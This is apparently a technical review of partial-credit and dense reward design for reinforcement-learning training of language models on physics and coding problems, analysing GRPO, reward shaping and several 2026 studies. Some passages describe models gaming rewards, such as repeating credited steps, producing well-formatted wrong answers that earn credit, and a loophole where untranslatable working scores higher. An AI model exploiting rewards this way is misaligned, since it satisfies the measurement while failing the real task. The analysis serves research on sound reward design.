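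Partial credit suggests an obvious potential, namely the share of the problem's results that the attempt has got right so far. In the block problem, Φ starts at 0, rises to 1/3 when the model states 196 J, and to 2/3 when it states 156.8 J. Over a whole attempt of T tokens, the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When γ is 1, the theorem requires a potential of zero in the final state, after the response has ended. The added rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt because s₀ is the problem before the model has written anything. Attempt B gains 1/3 for each correct energy and loses 2/3 when it ends, so its added rewards sum to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) likewise concludes that, in tasks that give a reward only at a goal, all attempts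 that miss the goal earn the same total if the final potential is zero.

Ordinary partial credit leaves out the charge at the end. The table compares the totals, with right answers always earning full marks.

| Attempt | Final-answer reward | Final-answer reward plus potential-based shaping | Ordinary partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (loses a factor of 2) | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
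| C (forgets friction) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| D (correct, uses speeds) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an attempt keeps its partial credit, its total reward still includes Φ(s_T), the potential of its final state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final state depends on what the learner does, so maximising this total is a different objective from maximising the original reward. The theorem therefore doesn't protect ordinary partial credit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* gives up this protection and keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode because they can speed up learning more.

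The protected version has no effect on GRPO, at least in its usual form. GRPO gives each attempt one total score and compares it with the group's mean, so a constant added to every attempt's score cancels out. A group in which every attempt is wrong still produces no update. To distinguish between two failed attempts, such a trainer would have to give them different total scores, which the theorem rules out.

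In classical tasks, trainers got both faster learning and the guarantee. In one experiment that Klassen describes, a learner had to cross a grid and pick up four numbered flags in order, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially shorten learning. Those learners estimate how good each action is and revise the estimates after every step, so an early reward is useful even if it is subtracted later. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several algorithms this kind of shaping produces the same updates as starting with better estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

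A trainer could instead weight each token by the rewards that come after it. In attempt B, the tokens after 156.8 J would then get a weight of −2/3, and the opening line would get 0. This weighting subtracts the rewards already given, which depend only on the text so far, so it doesn't change the update averaged over many attempts, and its only possible benefit is a less noisy update.

A reward that counts good steps can encourage a language model to repeat them, which is its version of riding in circles. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps that earn credit. To discourage this, it uses a judge that flags the repetition and deducts 0.3 if the attempt never reaches the right answer. A potential-based reward would need no such penalty, because writing 196 J a second time doesn't raise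 Φ. Neither would a fixed list of results, where each result earns credit only once.

### How partial credit reorders imperfect models

If every wrong attempt earns less than a right one, a model that is always right still gets the highest possible score. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) claims that its own form of partial credit has the same best policies as the final-answer reward. But a model in training is not always right, and partial credit can change how imperfect models rank against each other.

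A model that gets both energies right on every problem like the block problem but always makes a mistake in the last step earns 2/3 each time, for an average of 0.67. A second model that solves half the problems and earns nothing on the rest averages 0.50. Partial credit ranks the first model higher, even though it never gives a right answer. Under the final-answer reward, the models average 0 and 0.50, and potential-based shaping would also rank the second model higher.

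Giving less credit for the steps lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If the two energies together earn 0.4, the model that never finishes scores 0.40 and falls behind, but it would still beat a model that solves 30% of the problems and earns nothing on the rest. In general, a model that always earns a credit of w and never finishes outscores every model that solves less than a fraction w of the problems and earns nothing on the others.

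Real models can also rank in a different order by process score than by number of right answers. In Xu and colleagues' olympiad results, Grok-4.2 gave more right answers than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a slightly lower process score.

Training shifts one model between ways of working rather than choosing between finished models. Suppose a model always drops the factor of 2 when it uses energies, but gets the block problem right half the time when it uses speeds, as in attempt D. Partial credit will push it towards energies. That could help, since the model only has to fix one slip to be right every time. But whether it fixes the slip depends on how often it still produces the correct version, and partial credit affects that too.

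### Why a model can settle for a partly right answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how probability moves between responses during training. In their simplified setting there is one problem and a fixed list of possible responses. Each response y has a score called a logit, and the model's probability π(y) of giving that response is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This is the softmax function, which language models also use to choose tokens. If the responses have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the rate

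$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where r(y) is the response's reward and V is the average reward under the model's current probabilities. The bracket is the advantage, as in GRPO but without the division by the standard deviation. The factor π(y) is there because a response the model rarely gives contributes little to the update.

Suppose a model answers the block problem like attempt B 60% of the time, correctly 1% of the time, and in ways that earn nothing the other 39%. With partial credit, B earns 2/3 and the average reward is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.41. The correct response has the larger advantage, 0.59 against 0.26. But its logit grows at 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059, while B's grows at 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.154, 26 times as fast.

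The probabilities must sum to 1, so the correct response becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. If the worthless responses are all of one kind, the correct response's probability initially falls by 2.4% of its current value per unit of training time (the learning rate times the number of updates). Under the final-answer reward, the average reward is 0.01, so every wrong response has a negative advantage, and the correct response's probability initially rises by 1.5% of its current value per unit of training time.

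The problem then reinforces itself. As the model produces B more often, the average reward approaches 2/3 and nearly all responses earn the same amount. The correct response still has an advantage of 1/3, but it is now so rare that it hardly affects the update. Once only these two responses are left, the time the model needs to move away from B is inversely proportional to the correct response's probability. In GRPO, this state would appear as a new kind of dead group, in which every attempt earns 2/3 instead of 0.

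This pull occurs only when the partly right response is more likely than the correct one and its credit exceeds the current average reward. If the model already solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, the average is at least 0.7, so a credit of 2/3 is below average and training makes B less likely. Partial credit then does no harm, though the model hardly needs it. On the hard problems for which trainers want partial credit, the average is low, so even a small credit exceeds it.

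In GRPO, the sign of attempt B's advantage also depends on which other attempts are in its group. In a group of A, B, C and D with the partial credits from the table, B's group-normalised advantage is −0.30 and C's is −1.51. In a group of just B and C, B's advantage is +1, the same as A's under a final-answer reward when two attempts in the group are right and two are wrong.

### How far the proof reaches

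Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay learning by an arbitrarily long time if the correct response is rare enough to begin with. They compare the time needed to reach a high score under two rewards, which are identical except that one gives a middling response partial credit and the other gives it as little as the worst response. Giving a near miss 0 can therefore speed up learning, even if one believes it deserves 2/3 and considers the 0 an error.

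In a simulation with exact updates, the best response earned a reward of 1, the middling one 0.8 and all others −1. The model first put nearly all its probability on the middling response and stalled there. With that response's reward lowered to −1, the model moved straight to the best one. The delay was longer when the best response was rarer at the start, and trends were similar when the updates were estimated from samples.

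But the theorem's conditions are narrow. The worthless responses' combined starting probability can be at most a tenth of the middling response's reward, or 8% when that reward is 0.8. The correct response must start below about 1.4%. So the middling response must already have at least about 90% of the probability before training starts. The example with 60% doesn't meet these conditions, although the equation still gives its starting rates.

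The delay can be arbitrarily long, but the proof establishes only a small slowdown relative to learning without the middling payment. If the correct response starts with probability p, learning takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with the payment and at most order 1/p without it. Ignoring constants, the ratio between these bounds is p^(−1/13), which is 1.7 when p is one in a thousand and 2.9 when p is one in a million. The true ratio may be much larger, since these are only bounds.

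Shang and colleagues state three simplifications that matter when applying their result to a language model: the model is a linear softmax, it is trained on one problem, and it follows the exact gradient. The exact gradient favours the final-answer reward most, because a correct response with a probability of 1% contributes to every update. With 16 sampled attempts, 85% of groups would contain no correct response, and at a probability of one in 10,000, 99.8% would contain none. The theory therefore leaves out the groups that were the main reason for giving partial credit. Shang and colleagues recommend the final-answer reward only where the model has some chance of a fully correct response. They also cite work by Sun and colleagues on tasks where the model began with almost no chance of success. In that work, starting with partial credit and later switching to the final-answer reward beat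 using the final-answer reward throughout.

The analysis also assumes that credit is assigned without error. When a model judge scores a checklist, its bias and random errors change the calculation (see the section on judges).

### When the wrong attempt resembles the right one

So far the responses had nothing in common, but attempts A and B share most of their text. Shang and colleagues represent each response by a list of numbers, its feature vector, and measure the similarity of two responses by the inner product of their vectors. For vectors of length 1, the rate of change becomes

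$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big] + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,\big[r(z) - V\big]\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

so whatever training does to one response, it also does in part to the responses that resemble it. The table shows how fast the correct response's probability changes at the start of the 60%, 1% and 39% example. It compares no similarity between A and B with a similarity of 0.5, and assumes that neither resembles the worthless response.

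| Reward | No similarity between A and B | Similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Partial credit | −2.4% | +5.0% |

With a similarity of 0.5, rewarding B helps the model learn A more than five times as fast as the final-answer reward does. Below a similarity of about 0.16, rewarding B hinders learning A instead. These are only initial rates, but they agree with what Shang and colleagues prove. If the two responses have a negative inner product, the middling one delays learning even more and can prevent the model from ever reaching the correct one. If the inner product is positive, the middling response need not interfere, and if the two are extremely similar, the model may need the partial credit to reach the correct response at all.

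### Half marks for half the instructions

Shang and colleagues then tested the prediction by training a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. They took prompts from the UltraFeedback collection and gave each one two instructions from IFBench, a test of instruction following. One such instruction is that the response must start with a verb. Within each dataset, every prompt had the same pair of instructions. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

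When the model was noticeably more likely to follow one instruction than the other before training, rewarding each separately could leave it following only the easier one, whereas rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When it followed the two about equally often at first, either reward tended to work well.

Once the model always follows the easy instruction, a response earns 0.5 or 1 under partial credit and 0 or 1 under the strict reward, and GRPO's normalisation turns both into the same advantages. If partial credit leaves the model worse off, it must do so earlier, while training on the easy instruction makes the rare responses that follow the hard one even rarer.

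Shang and colleagues also report an exception. In some cases where the model was much more likely at first to follow one instruction than the other, it learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the strict reward. So the starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward is better.

Physics problems differ from these pairs of instructions in two ways, one that makes partial credit riskier and one that makes it more useful. In the five-step problem of the first section, partly right attempts are far more likely than fully right ones, which is the dangerous case judging by the starting probabilities. But the later steps of a derivation use the earlier ones, whereas starting a response with a verb may do nothing for the other instruction. A partly right derivation can also share most of its text with a correct one, which is when rewarding it helps most. Attempt B has the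 same two energies as attempt A and would need only a factor of 2 to match it. Attempt C shares only the first energy, and a model that learns to write C also learns to ignore the floor.

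## Does credit for units and equations teach physics?

Rewarding a partly right attempt helps most when the attempt resembles a correct one. A program can easily check for units and well-formed equations, and nearly every correct solution has them, but so do most wrong ones. In *Physics-R1*, the source of the example of a wrong answer that earned 0.45, an independent researcher trained the same model with and without such credit, and the model did better without it on three of four tests. Yang and colleagues also gave credit for physics in the intermediate steps and reported large gains, but their program checked for very different things.

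### What the Physics-R1 reward looks for

The dense reward has five terms, and the total cannot go above 1 or below −1.

| Term | Value | What earns or loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The final answer matches the reference, within 1% for numbers |
| Format | +0.10 | The attempt puts something in the answer box |
| Units | +0.15 | At least one number has a unit after it, and the program recognises every unit it finds |
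| Equations | +0.20 | At least one fraction has a top and a bottom that both parse as algebra |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The answer is more than 5% away from the value that balances an energy or momentum sum |

The paper calls the units term "dimensional consistency", but the program never compares dimensions. Copying "4 kg" from the block problem earns the 0.15 for units, and writing the ½ in ½kx² as a typeset fraction earns the 0.20 for equations. An attempt that does both and then boxes "7 m" scores 0.45, the same as attempts B and C. If A, B, C and D formed one group, their group-normalised advantages would be +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as under the final-answer reward.

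The conservation term comes closest to checking physics. About 3,100 problems in the study's collection include a list of the quantities going in and out. The program treats the model's answer as the missing entry, calculates that entry from the others, and subtracts 0.25 if the answer is too far off. If the block problem asked for the spring's energy, an answer of 196 J would lose the 0.25, because the correct value is 196 − 39.2 = 156.8 J. But this only checks the final answer again with a looser tolerance, and no term in the reward checks an intermediate value.

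Credit is capped at 1, and a right answer already earns 1, so the extra credit for units and fractions can only distinguish wrong attempts from one another.

### Eight attempts at one problem

The paper's worked example is a group of eight attempts, four right and four wrong, at a problem whose answer is 19.6 N. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the rewards.

| Attempt | Boxed answer | Working | Dense reward | Advantage, final-answer reward | Advantage, dense reward |
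|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 19.6 | From full to almost none | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 5 | 42.0 | Units and a fraction | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 19.8 | Units only | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| 7 | 42.0 | A fraction only | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 8 | None | Rambling | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

For the dense reward, the paper gives +1.04 for each right attempt and −0.55, −1.00, −0.93 and −1.69 for the wrong ones. These values do not follow from its rewards, which have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.392. The values in the table come from that mean and standard deviation.

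The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction. Attempt 6 makes a small arithmetic slip that puts it just outside the 1% tolerance, while attempt 5 is wrong by more than a factor of two. Yet training pushes attempt 6 down twice as hard as attempt 5, because attempt 5 contains a fraction. Even attempt 7, which gives the same answer as attempt 5 but without units, fares better than attempt 6.

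Training at least discourages every wrong attempt in this group. If the model had produced only the four wrong ones, their advantages would be +1.23 for attempt 5, 0 for attempt 6, +0.31 for attempt 7 and −1.54 for attempt 8. The model would learn to write more attempts like attempt 5 and nothing from attempt 6, the near miss. Researchers want partial credit mainly for groups where every attempt is wrong, and in this example the reward's ranking of those attempts is nearly useless.

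### An argument from variance

*Physics-R1* also gives a theoretical argument for the final-answer reward: it gives the advantages in a group a variance of exactly 1, which the paper calls the maximum possible for a normalised group. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't favour either reward, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives any set of rewards a variance of 1 unless they are all equal. The recalculated dense advantages in the table also have a variance of 1. The printed ones have a variance of 1.17, which is another sign that they contain an error.

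The paper also makes a better argument, that dense credit shrinks the advantage of the right attempts. The squares of the advantages in a group of eight always add up to 8, so any differences among the wrong attempts reduce the difference between right and wrong. In the worked example, the advantage of the right attempts drops from +1.00 to +0.96. The paper prints +1.04, which would be an increase and contradict its own argument. A 4% drop could hardly explain a gap of several points after training.

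The loss grows when right answers are rare. Suppose a group of 16 has one right attempt, four like attempt 5, four like attempt 6, four like attempt 7 and three like attempt 8. The dense reward cuts the right attempt's advantage from +3.87 to +2.97 and gives each of the four neat attempts that answer 42.0 an advantage of +0.59. Those four advantages add up to 2.4, about four-fifths of the right attempt's. About 41% of the group's reward variance comes from differences in appearance among the wrong attempts.

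Any partial credit has this drawback, including credit for correct intermediate values. The drawback is acceptable if the ranking of the wrong attempts carries information about physics.

### What happened in training

The study started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, and trained it on 2,268 physics problems with 16 attempts per group. The training algorithm was closely related to GRPO and normalises rewards in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and a problem with several parts counted as correct only if every part was right. After 60 training steps, about two and a half passes through the problems, the two versions scored as follows.

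| Test | Before training (%) | Final-answer reward (%) | Dense reward (%) | Lead of final-answer reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason (exam and competition problems) | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 | +8.9 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 | +4.9 |
| PhysOlym-A (olympiad problems collected for the study) | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 | +6.4 |
| PhysUniBench (undergraduate, open-ended questions) | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | −0.7 |

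On two multiple-choice tests the dense reward led by 0.3 and 0.6 points, which is practically a tie.

The paper's explanation is that the dense reward taught form. It found that the dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of attempts within groups, and that 87% of these changes were in the all-wrong subgroup. The second figure is less surprising than it sounds, since the cap leaves nearly all right attempts tied and no wrong attempt can overtake a right one. But it does confirm that the extra terms affected little besides the ranking of wrong answers.

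The format credit was also redundant. A right answer outside the box earns 0 under the final-answer reward, so the model learns to use the box anyway. The researcher read 30 of the roughly 92 PhysOlym-A problems that the model learned to solve with the final-answer reward, and one recurring change was that the model now committed to a boxed answer. Training did not fill real gaps in knowledge, and the model still got graduate-level perturbation theory problems wrong.

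The comparison rests on one run with the dense reward and three with the final-answer reward. Those three runs differ only in their seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They scored 32.2, 43.1 and 43.4 on PhysReason, so changing the seed alone can move the score by more than the 8.9-point gap between the rewards. The olympiad results are more consistent, because all three final-answer runs beat the dense run by at least 4.8 points on OlympiadBench-Physics and 5.8 on PhysOlym-A. Measuring how much the dense reward's results vary would still take more runs.

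The comparison depends on the choice of judge. The researcher had a second model, Qwen3-32B, grade the same answers with the same instructions, and it was more lenient with every model. On PhysReason, the dense run rose by 30.3 points to 53.5%, while the final-answer run with the same seed rose by 19.7 points to 51.9%. On PhysUniBench, the dense run's lead widened from 0.7 to 3.6 points. The dense reward therefore came out ahead on both tests where the second judge graded the dense run. The paper suggests that the dense reward produces well-presented near misses, which a lenient judge accepts. That fits the rest of its account, but the study's human-graded sample comes from a different test and a different model, so it can't show which judge was right. The second judge didn't grade the dense run on the two olympiad tests, where the final-answer reward's lead is most consistent.

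The training problems were also poorly suited to showing the benefits of partial credit. Before training, the researcher removed every problem that the untrained model always or never solved, about 22% of the total. The final-answer reward gives no signal on the problems it never solved.

The study also did not run the terms separately. Its table of single-term experiments has results only for the two complete rewards, so the 0.20 term for fractions might have caused all the damage and the 0.15 term for units none of it. Since no term compares an intermediate value with a reference, the result is not evidence for or against giving credit for a correct intermediate value such as 196 J.

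### Paying for the right model of the problem

Yang and colleagues argue instead that language models often fail at physics because they set up the wrong situation and then reason consistently about it, as attempt C does when it treats the rough floor as smooth. Their reward therefore has one part for the setup and another for the derivation.

To make this possible, the model must write its attempt in two blocks. In the first, it lists the objects, conditions, governing equations and a plan for each question, and chooses a way to organise the problem, such as a timeline or a set of coordinates. In the second, it solves the problem in pseudocode.

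The modelling reward scores the first block. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, pulls three kinds of item out of it: laws with the quantities they apply to, pairs of equations that share a variable, and the assumptions behind each equation. It does the same for a reference made from the problem and its worked solution. A program then matches the two lists, with help from GPT-4o-mini where the wording or notation differs, and calculates for each kind of item

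$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where P is the share of the attempt's items that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's items that appear in the attempt. The modelling reward is the average of the three scores.

For the block problem, a reference might contain three laws, for the energy gained on the ramp, the energy lost to friction and the energy stored in the spring. Attempt C would have two of them and no irrelevant laws, so P = 1, R = 2/3 and F₁ = 0.8. An attempt that lists all three plus three irrelevant laws would have P = 1/2 and R = 1, so F₁ = 0.67. Adding irrelevant laws lowers the score here, whereas in *Physics-R1* a single stray fraction earned full marks for equations.

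The consistency reward, which the paper calls the solving reward, scores the second block. A small frozen model translates the pseudocode into a Python program, and a checker written for that problem runs tests on it. The checkers draw on a library of 147 templates for physical laws. Some tests check relations such as energy conservation or force balance. Others check that the intermediate values, steps and final answer agree, and a third kind changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The reward is the share of tests passed, out of an average of about seven per attempt.

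Tests that change an input are hard to pass by imitating the look of a solution. Suppose the checker doubles the length of the rough patch in the block problem from 4 m to 8 m. The correct compression falls from 0.626 m to 0.542 m, but attempt C's program still returns 0.700 m and fails. Attempt B's compression falls from 0.443 m to 0.383 m, the same proportion as the correct one, so B might pass this test. It would fail an energy balance check.

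One of the paper's cases shows why it scores the derivation separately from the setup. A charged ball enters an electric field with speed √(gR) and climbs a quarter-circle rail of radius R. In two attempts, the model correctly lists gravity, the electric force and the push of the rail. In one, it adds up the work done by each force and finds a speed of √(3gR) at the top. In the other, it correctly cancels the vertical forces but leaves out the field's sideways push, so it finds that the speed doesn't change. Everything it derives afterwards is consistent with the wrong speed. A check that compares the gain in kinetic energy with the missing work, mgR, catches the mistake, while a search for units and fractions would miss it.

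The total reward is 0.4 times the modelling reward, plus 0.4 times the consistency reward, plus 0.2 for a correct final answer. An attempt that sets up the problem perfectly and passes every test but ends in a wrong simplification earns 0.8, while a right answer that earns no other credit gets 0.2. By the argument of the previous section, this reward should have a high risk of teaching the model to settle for partly right attempts.

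The translation step may also leave a loophole. If the translator produces no code, the trainer drops the consistency reward and rescales the other two, so a wrong attempt with a perfect setup earns 0.67. If the code runs but fails every test, the same attempt earns 0.40. A model could therefore earn more for working that the translator can't turn into code than for working that is clearly wrong.

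### Results by difficulty

Yang and colleagues trained several models on 1,080 PhysReason problems and tested them on the remaining 120. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which is related to the model in *Physics-R1*. The scores measure the share of sub-questions answered correctly in each problem, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Reward | Easy (30 problems) | Medium (30) | Difficult (25) | Knowledge recall (35) | All (120) |
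|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Final answer only | 39.1 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 47.3 | 32.8 |
| Modelling + answer | 48.3 | 39.8 | 17.6 | 63.0 | 44.0 |
| Consistency + answer | 47.6 | 36.3 | 24.2 | 66.0 | 45.3 |
| All three | 57.6 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 64.0 | 47.9 |

The overall gain over the final-answer reward is 15.1 points. The full reward scored between 47.3 and 49.1 across three seeds, so luck in the training run doesn't explain the gain.

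The pattern by difficulty is weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues argue that the consistency reward matters most on difficult problems, where long derivations give a model more chances to break a physical law, and that the modelling reward matters most where the main task is to pick the right law. On difficult problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.5 when rewarded for the final answer alone, 17.6 with the modelling reward and 24.2 with the consistency reward. But there were only 25 difficult problems, so the 6.6-point gap between the two rewards amounts to fewer than two problems. On a smaller 4-billion-parameter model, the two rewards scored nearly the same, 19.8 and 20.6. On knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the consistency reward, and the smaller one did clearly better with the modelling reward.

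The bigger uncertainty is how much of the 15.1 points comes from the reward. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to imitate worked solutions. The models trained with the new reward imitated solutions rewritten into the two-block format, and the others imitated the original ones. A run that combined the rewritten solutions with a final-answer reward would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include one.

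Other runs partly answer this question. When Yang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the full reward raised the model's score from 30.0% to 37.3%, less than half the original improvement. Under the same conditions, the model reached 31.4% when the reward came from a language model that compared each response with the reference solution. Using the rewritten solutions for that comparison raised the score only to 32.9%, so the format alone doesn't produce the gain. On difficult problems, the model trained with the full reward but no imitation stage scored 15.8%, only 2.5 percentage points above the untrained model's 13.3%.

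Performance on unfamiliar problems is better evidence that the model learned some physics. The models trained on PhysReason were tested on 236 olympiad problems without any further training or checkers. The model trained with the full reward solved 15.2%, and the one trained on final answers solved 6.2%. On the 500 problems of PHYBench, they scored 10.5% and 5.8%. The difference in imitation data affects these comparisons too. The only like-for-like comparison of the two rewards used the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Both models were trained without the imitation stage, and the full-reward model solved 17 problems (56.7%) while the final-answer model solved 14 (46.7%).

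There is also little sign that the model's training got stuck at mediocre attempts. Yang and colleagues sampled up to 100 attempts per PhysReason problem and kept the best one. As the number of attempts grew, the model trained on final answers fell below the untrained model, while the one trained with the full reward stayed above both. Under this reward, partly right attempts share a correct setup with the right ones, which is the case where partial credit should help according to the theory.

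The method works best where a law translates easily into a test. On a second set of university problems, the model trained with the full reward scored 42.7% in electromagnetism, against 25.0% with the final-answer reward. In quantum mechanics it scored 21.9%, above the 16.3% with the final-answer reward but below the 23.8% with a simple one-to-five grade from a language model. Yang and colleagues suggest that their scoring picks up explicit coordinate frames more readily than abstract operator algebra. The test has only 17 electromagnetism problems and 20 quantum ones.

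### When a judge grades the unit and the principle

Asking a language model whether the stated unit and principle are right checks more than a search for any unit does, and takes less work than a program that tests the derivation. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) tried this in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* on two small models that read images. They trained each model three times per reward on 2,000 illustrated physics problems from the PhyX collection.

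One reward added a format score, for filling in four labelled sections, to an answer score from a judge. The other was a rubric:

$$r = 0.50\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{principle}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{unit}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.08\,r_{\text{format}}$$

A judge model graded everything except the format, and a response without reasoning lost 40% of its total score. A wrong answer with the right principle, the right unit and a valid derivation earned 0.48. That is close to the 0.45 that a well-formatted but nonsensical response could earn in *Physics-R1*, but here the credit depends on correct physics.

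The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 other PhyX problems and on SciBench, a set of textbook problems that the models had not trained on.

| Reward | Gemma 4 E2B, PhyX | Gemma 4 E2B, SciBench | Molmo2-O 7B, PhyX | Molmo2-O 7B, SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Format only | 7.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Format + answer | 18.3 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
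| Rubric | 17.8 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The models learned little physics from format credit alone. For Gemma, the rubric did about as well as the simpler reward. For Molmo it did much worse, though the standard deviation across its three runs on PhyX (4.3 points) was nearly as large as the score. This experiment has a sturdier design than the one in *Physics-R1* because it has repeated runs for every reward, and the judge that graded the final test, Claude Haiku 5.5, played no part in training.

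This comparison can't isolate the effect of the unit term either, because the rubric changed several things at once, including a penalty for length. The simpler reward also wasn't strictly based on the final answer, since it gave half marks for partly correct answers. At most, the results suggest that giving a tenth of the reward for the right unit and slightly more for the right principle doesn't add much once the answer itself earns credit. A model that answers fewer than one question in ten correctly may also have bigger problems than units, such as reading the picture.

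### Units as a condition

A trainer can also use units the other way round, and give nothing for getting them right but withhold everything for getting them wrong. Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, did this for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of measurements. Their reward is

$$R = \text{readable} \times \text{consistent} \times \big(w_1 \cdot \text{similarity} + w_2 \cdot \text{match} + w_3 \cdot \text{fit}\big)$$

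The first factor is 1 if a program can read the formula, and the second is 1 if the formula's dimensions are consistent and match the quantity it should give. Otherwise, each is 0. The bracket contains three kinds of credit, weighted by the w's: how closely the formula's structure resembles the true one, whether the two structures are identical when numerical coefficients are ignored, and how well the formula fits the data.

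Because the first two factors multiply the rest, consistent units earn no credit by themselves. An attempt like number 5 in the *Physics-R1* example would get no credit just for mentioning newtons. A solver who leaves the spring stiffness k out of the block formula would also earn nothing, even though most of the formula is right. Attempts B and C both pass the condition, so their credit depends on the bracket.

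Requiring correct dimensions would barely change an ordinary final-answer reward, since a right answer already has them. The requirement matters here because the bracket gives partial credit to wrong formulas, and it limits which ones can receive that credit.

The drawback is a sparser reward. If only one attempt in ten has consistent dimensions, all eight attempts in a group earn zero 43% of the time. At three in ten, this falls to 6%. Yao and colleagues first train the model to imitate correct formulas, which should move the share of consistent attempts toward the higher end of this range before reinforcement learning begins. Their problems also specify the physical quantity that each variable stands for, which avoids the trouble that notation causes in ordinary physics solutions.

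With an additional search at test time, their system found the exact structure of 58% of the formulas in a standard set drawn from Feynman's physics lectures. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the condition on units contributes.

It is also unclear how much physics such training could teach. Yao and colleagues generated their 160,000 training formulas at random, then randomly assigned physical quantities to the variables until the dimensions worked out. A formula that sets an energy equal to a force times a length times the sine of a ratio of two masses would qualify. A model can learn from such examples to make its equations dimensionally consistent, but not which physical laws hold.

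## Does paying for the share of tests passed produce correct programs?

When the answer to a problem is a program, the trainer can give partial credit without a marking scheme or a judge. The trainer runs the model's code on a set of test inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and uses the pass rate, the fraction of tests passed, as the reward. Most collections of programming problems already include tests, so giving partial credit takes almost no extra work.

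Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the spring's compression in the block problem, and five tests call it with rough patches of 0, 0.4, 1, 4 and 8 m, accepting answers within 5%. A function that ignores friction, like attempt C, is exactly right at 0 m and close enough at 0.4 m and 1 m, so it scores 3/5. A function that drops the factor of 2, like attempt B, is 29% too low on every input and scores 0, although a teacher would rank it above the one that ignores friction.

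### A comparison on contest problems

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained models with either the pass rate or the final-answer reward, keeping everything else the same. The models trained on 3,521 competition-style Python problems from two public collections, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and were tested on 403 later problems from the same sources. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem, so a model saw each problem about 14 times.

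They ran GRPO on three models. On one of them they also ran RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The difference between GRPO and RLOO matters most when every program in a group is wrong. If one program passes a tenth of its tests and the others get zero reward, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a fully correct program in its place, but RLOO reinforces it only a tenth as strongly.

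The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. "One try" is the chance that a single program passes every test, and "sixteen tries" is the chance that at least one of 16 programs does.

| Model and method | One try, final-answer reward | One try, pass rate | Sixteen tries, final-answer reward | Sixteen tries, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
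| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one try per problem, rewarding the pass rate and rewarding the final answer give nearly the same score on two of the three models, and rewarding the pass rate scores 2.2 points lower on Qwen3-4B. With sixteen tries, rewarding the pass rate scores lower in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or seven to nine problems. These results show no sign of a gain from rewarding the pass rate, but they are only weak evidence of harm. In the first comparison, only the model trained on final answers solved 15 of the test problems, and only the model trained on pass rates solved another 8, a split that could easily be due to chance.

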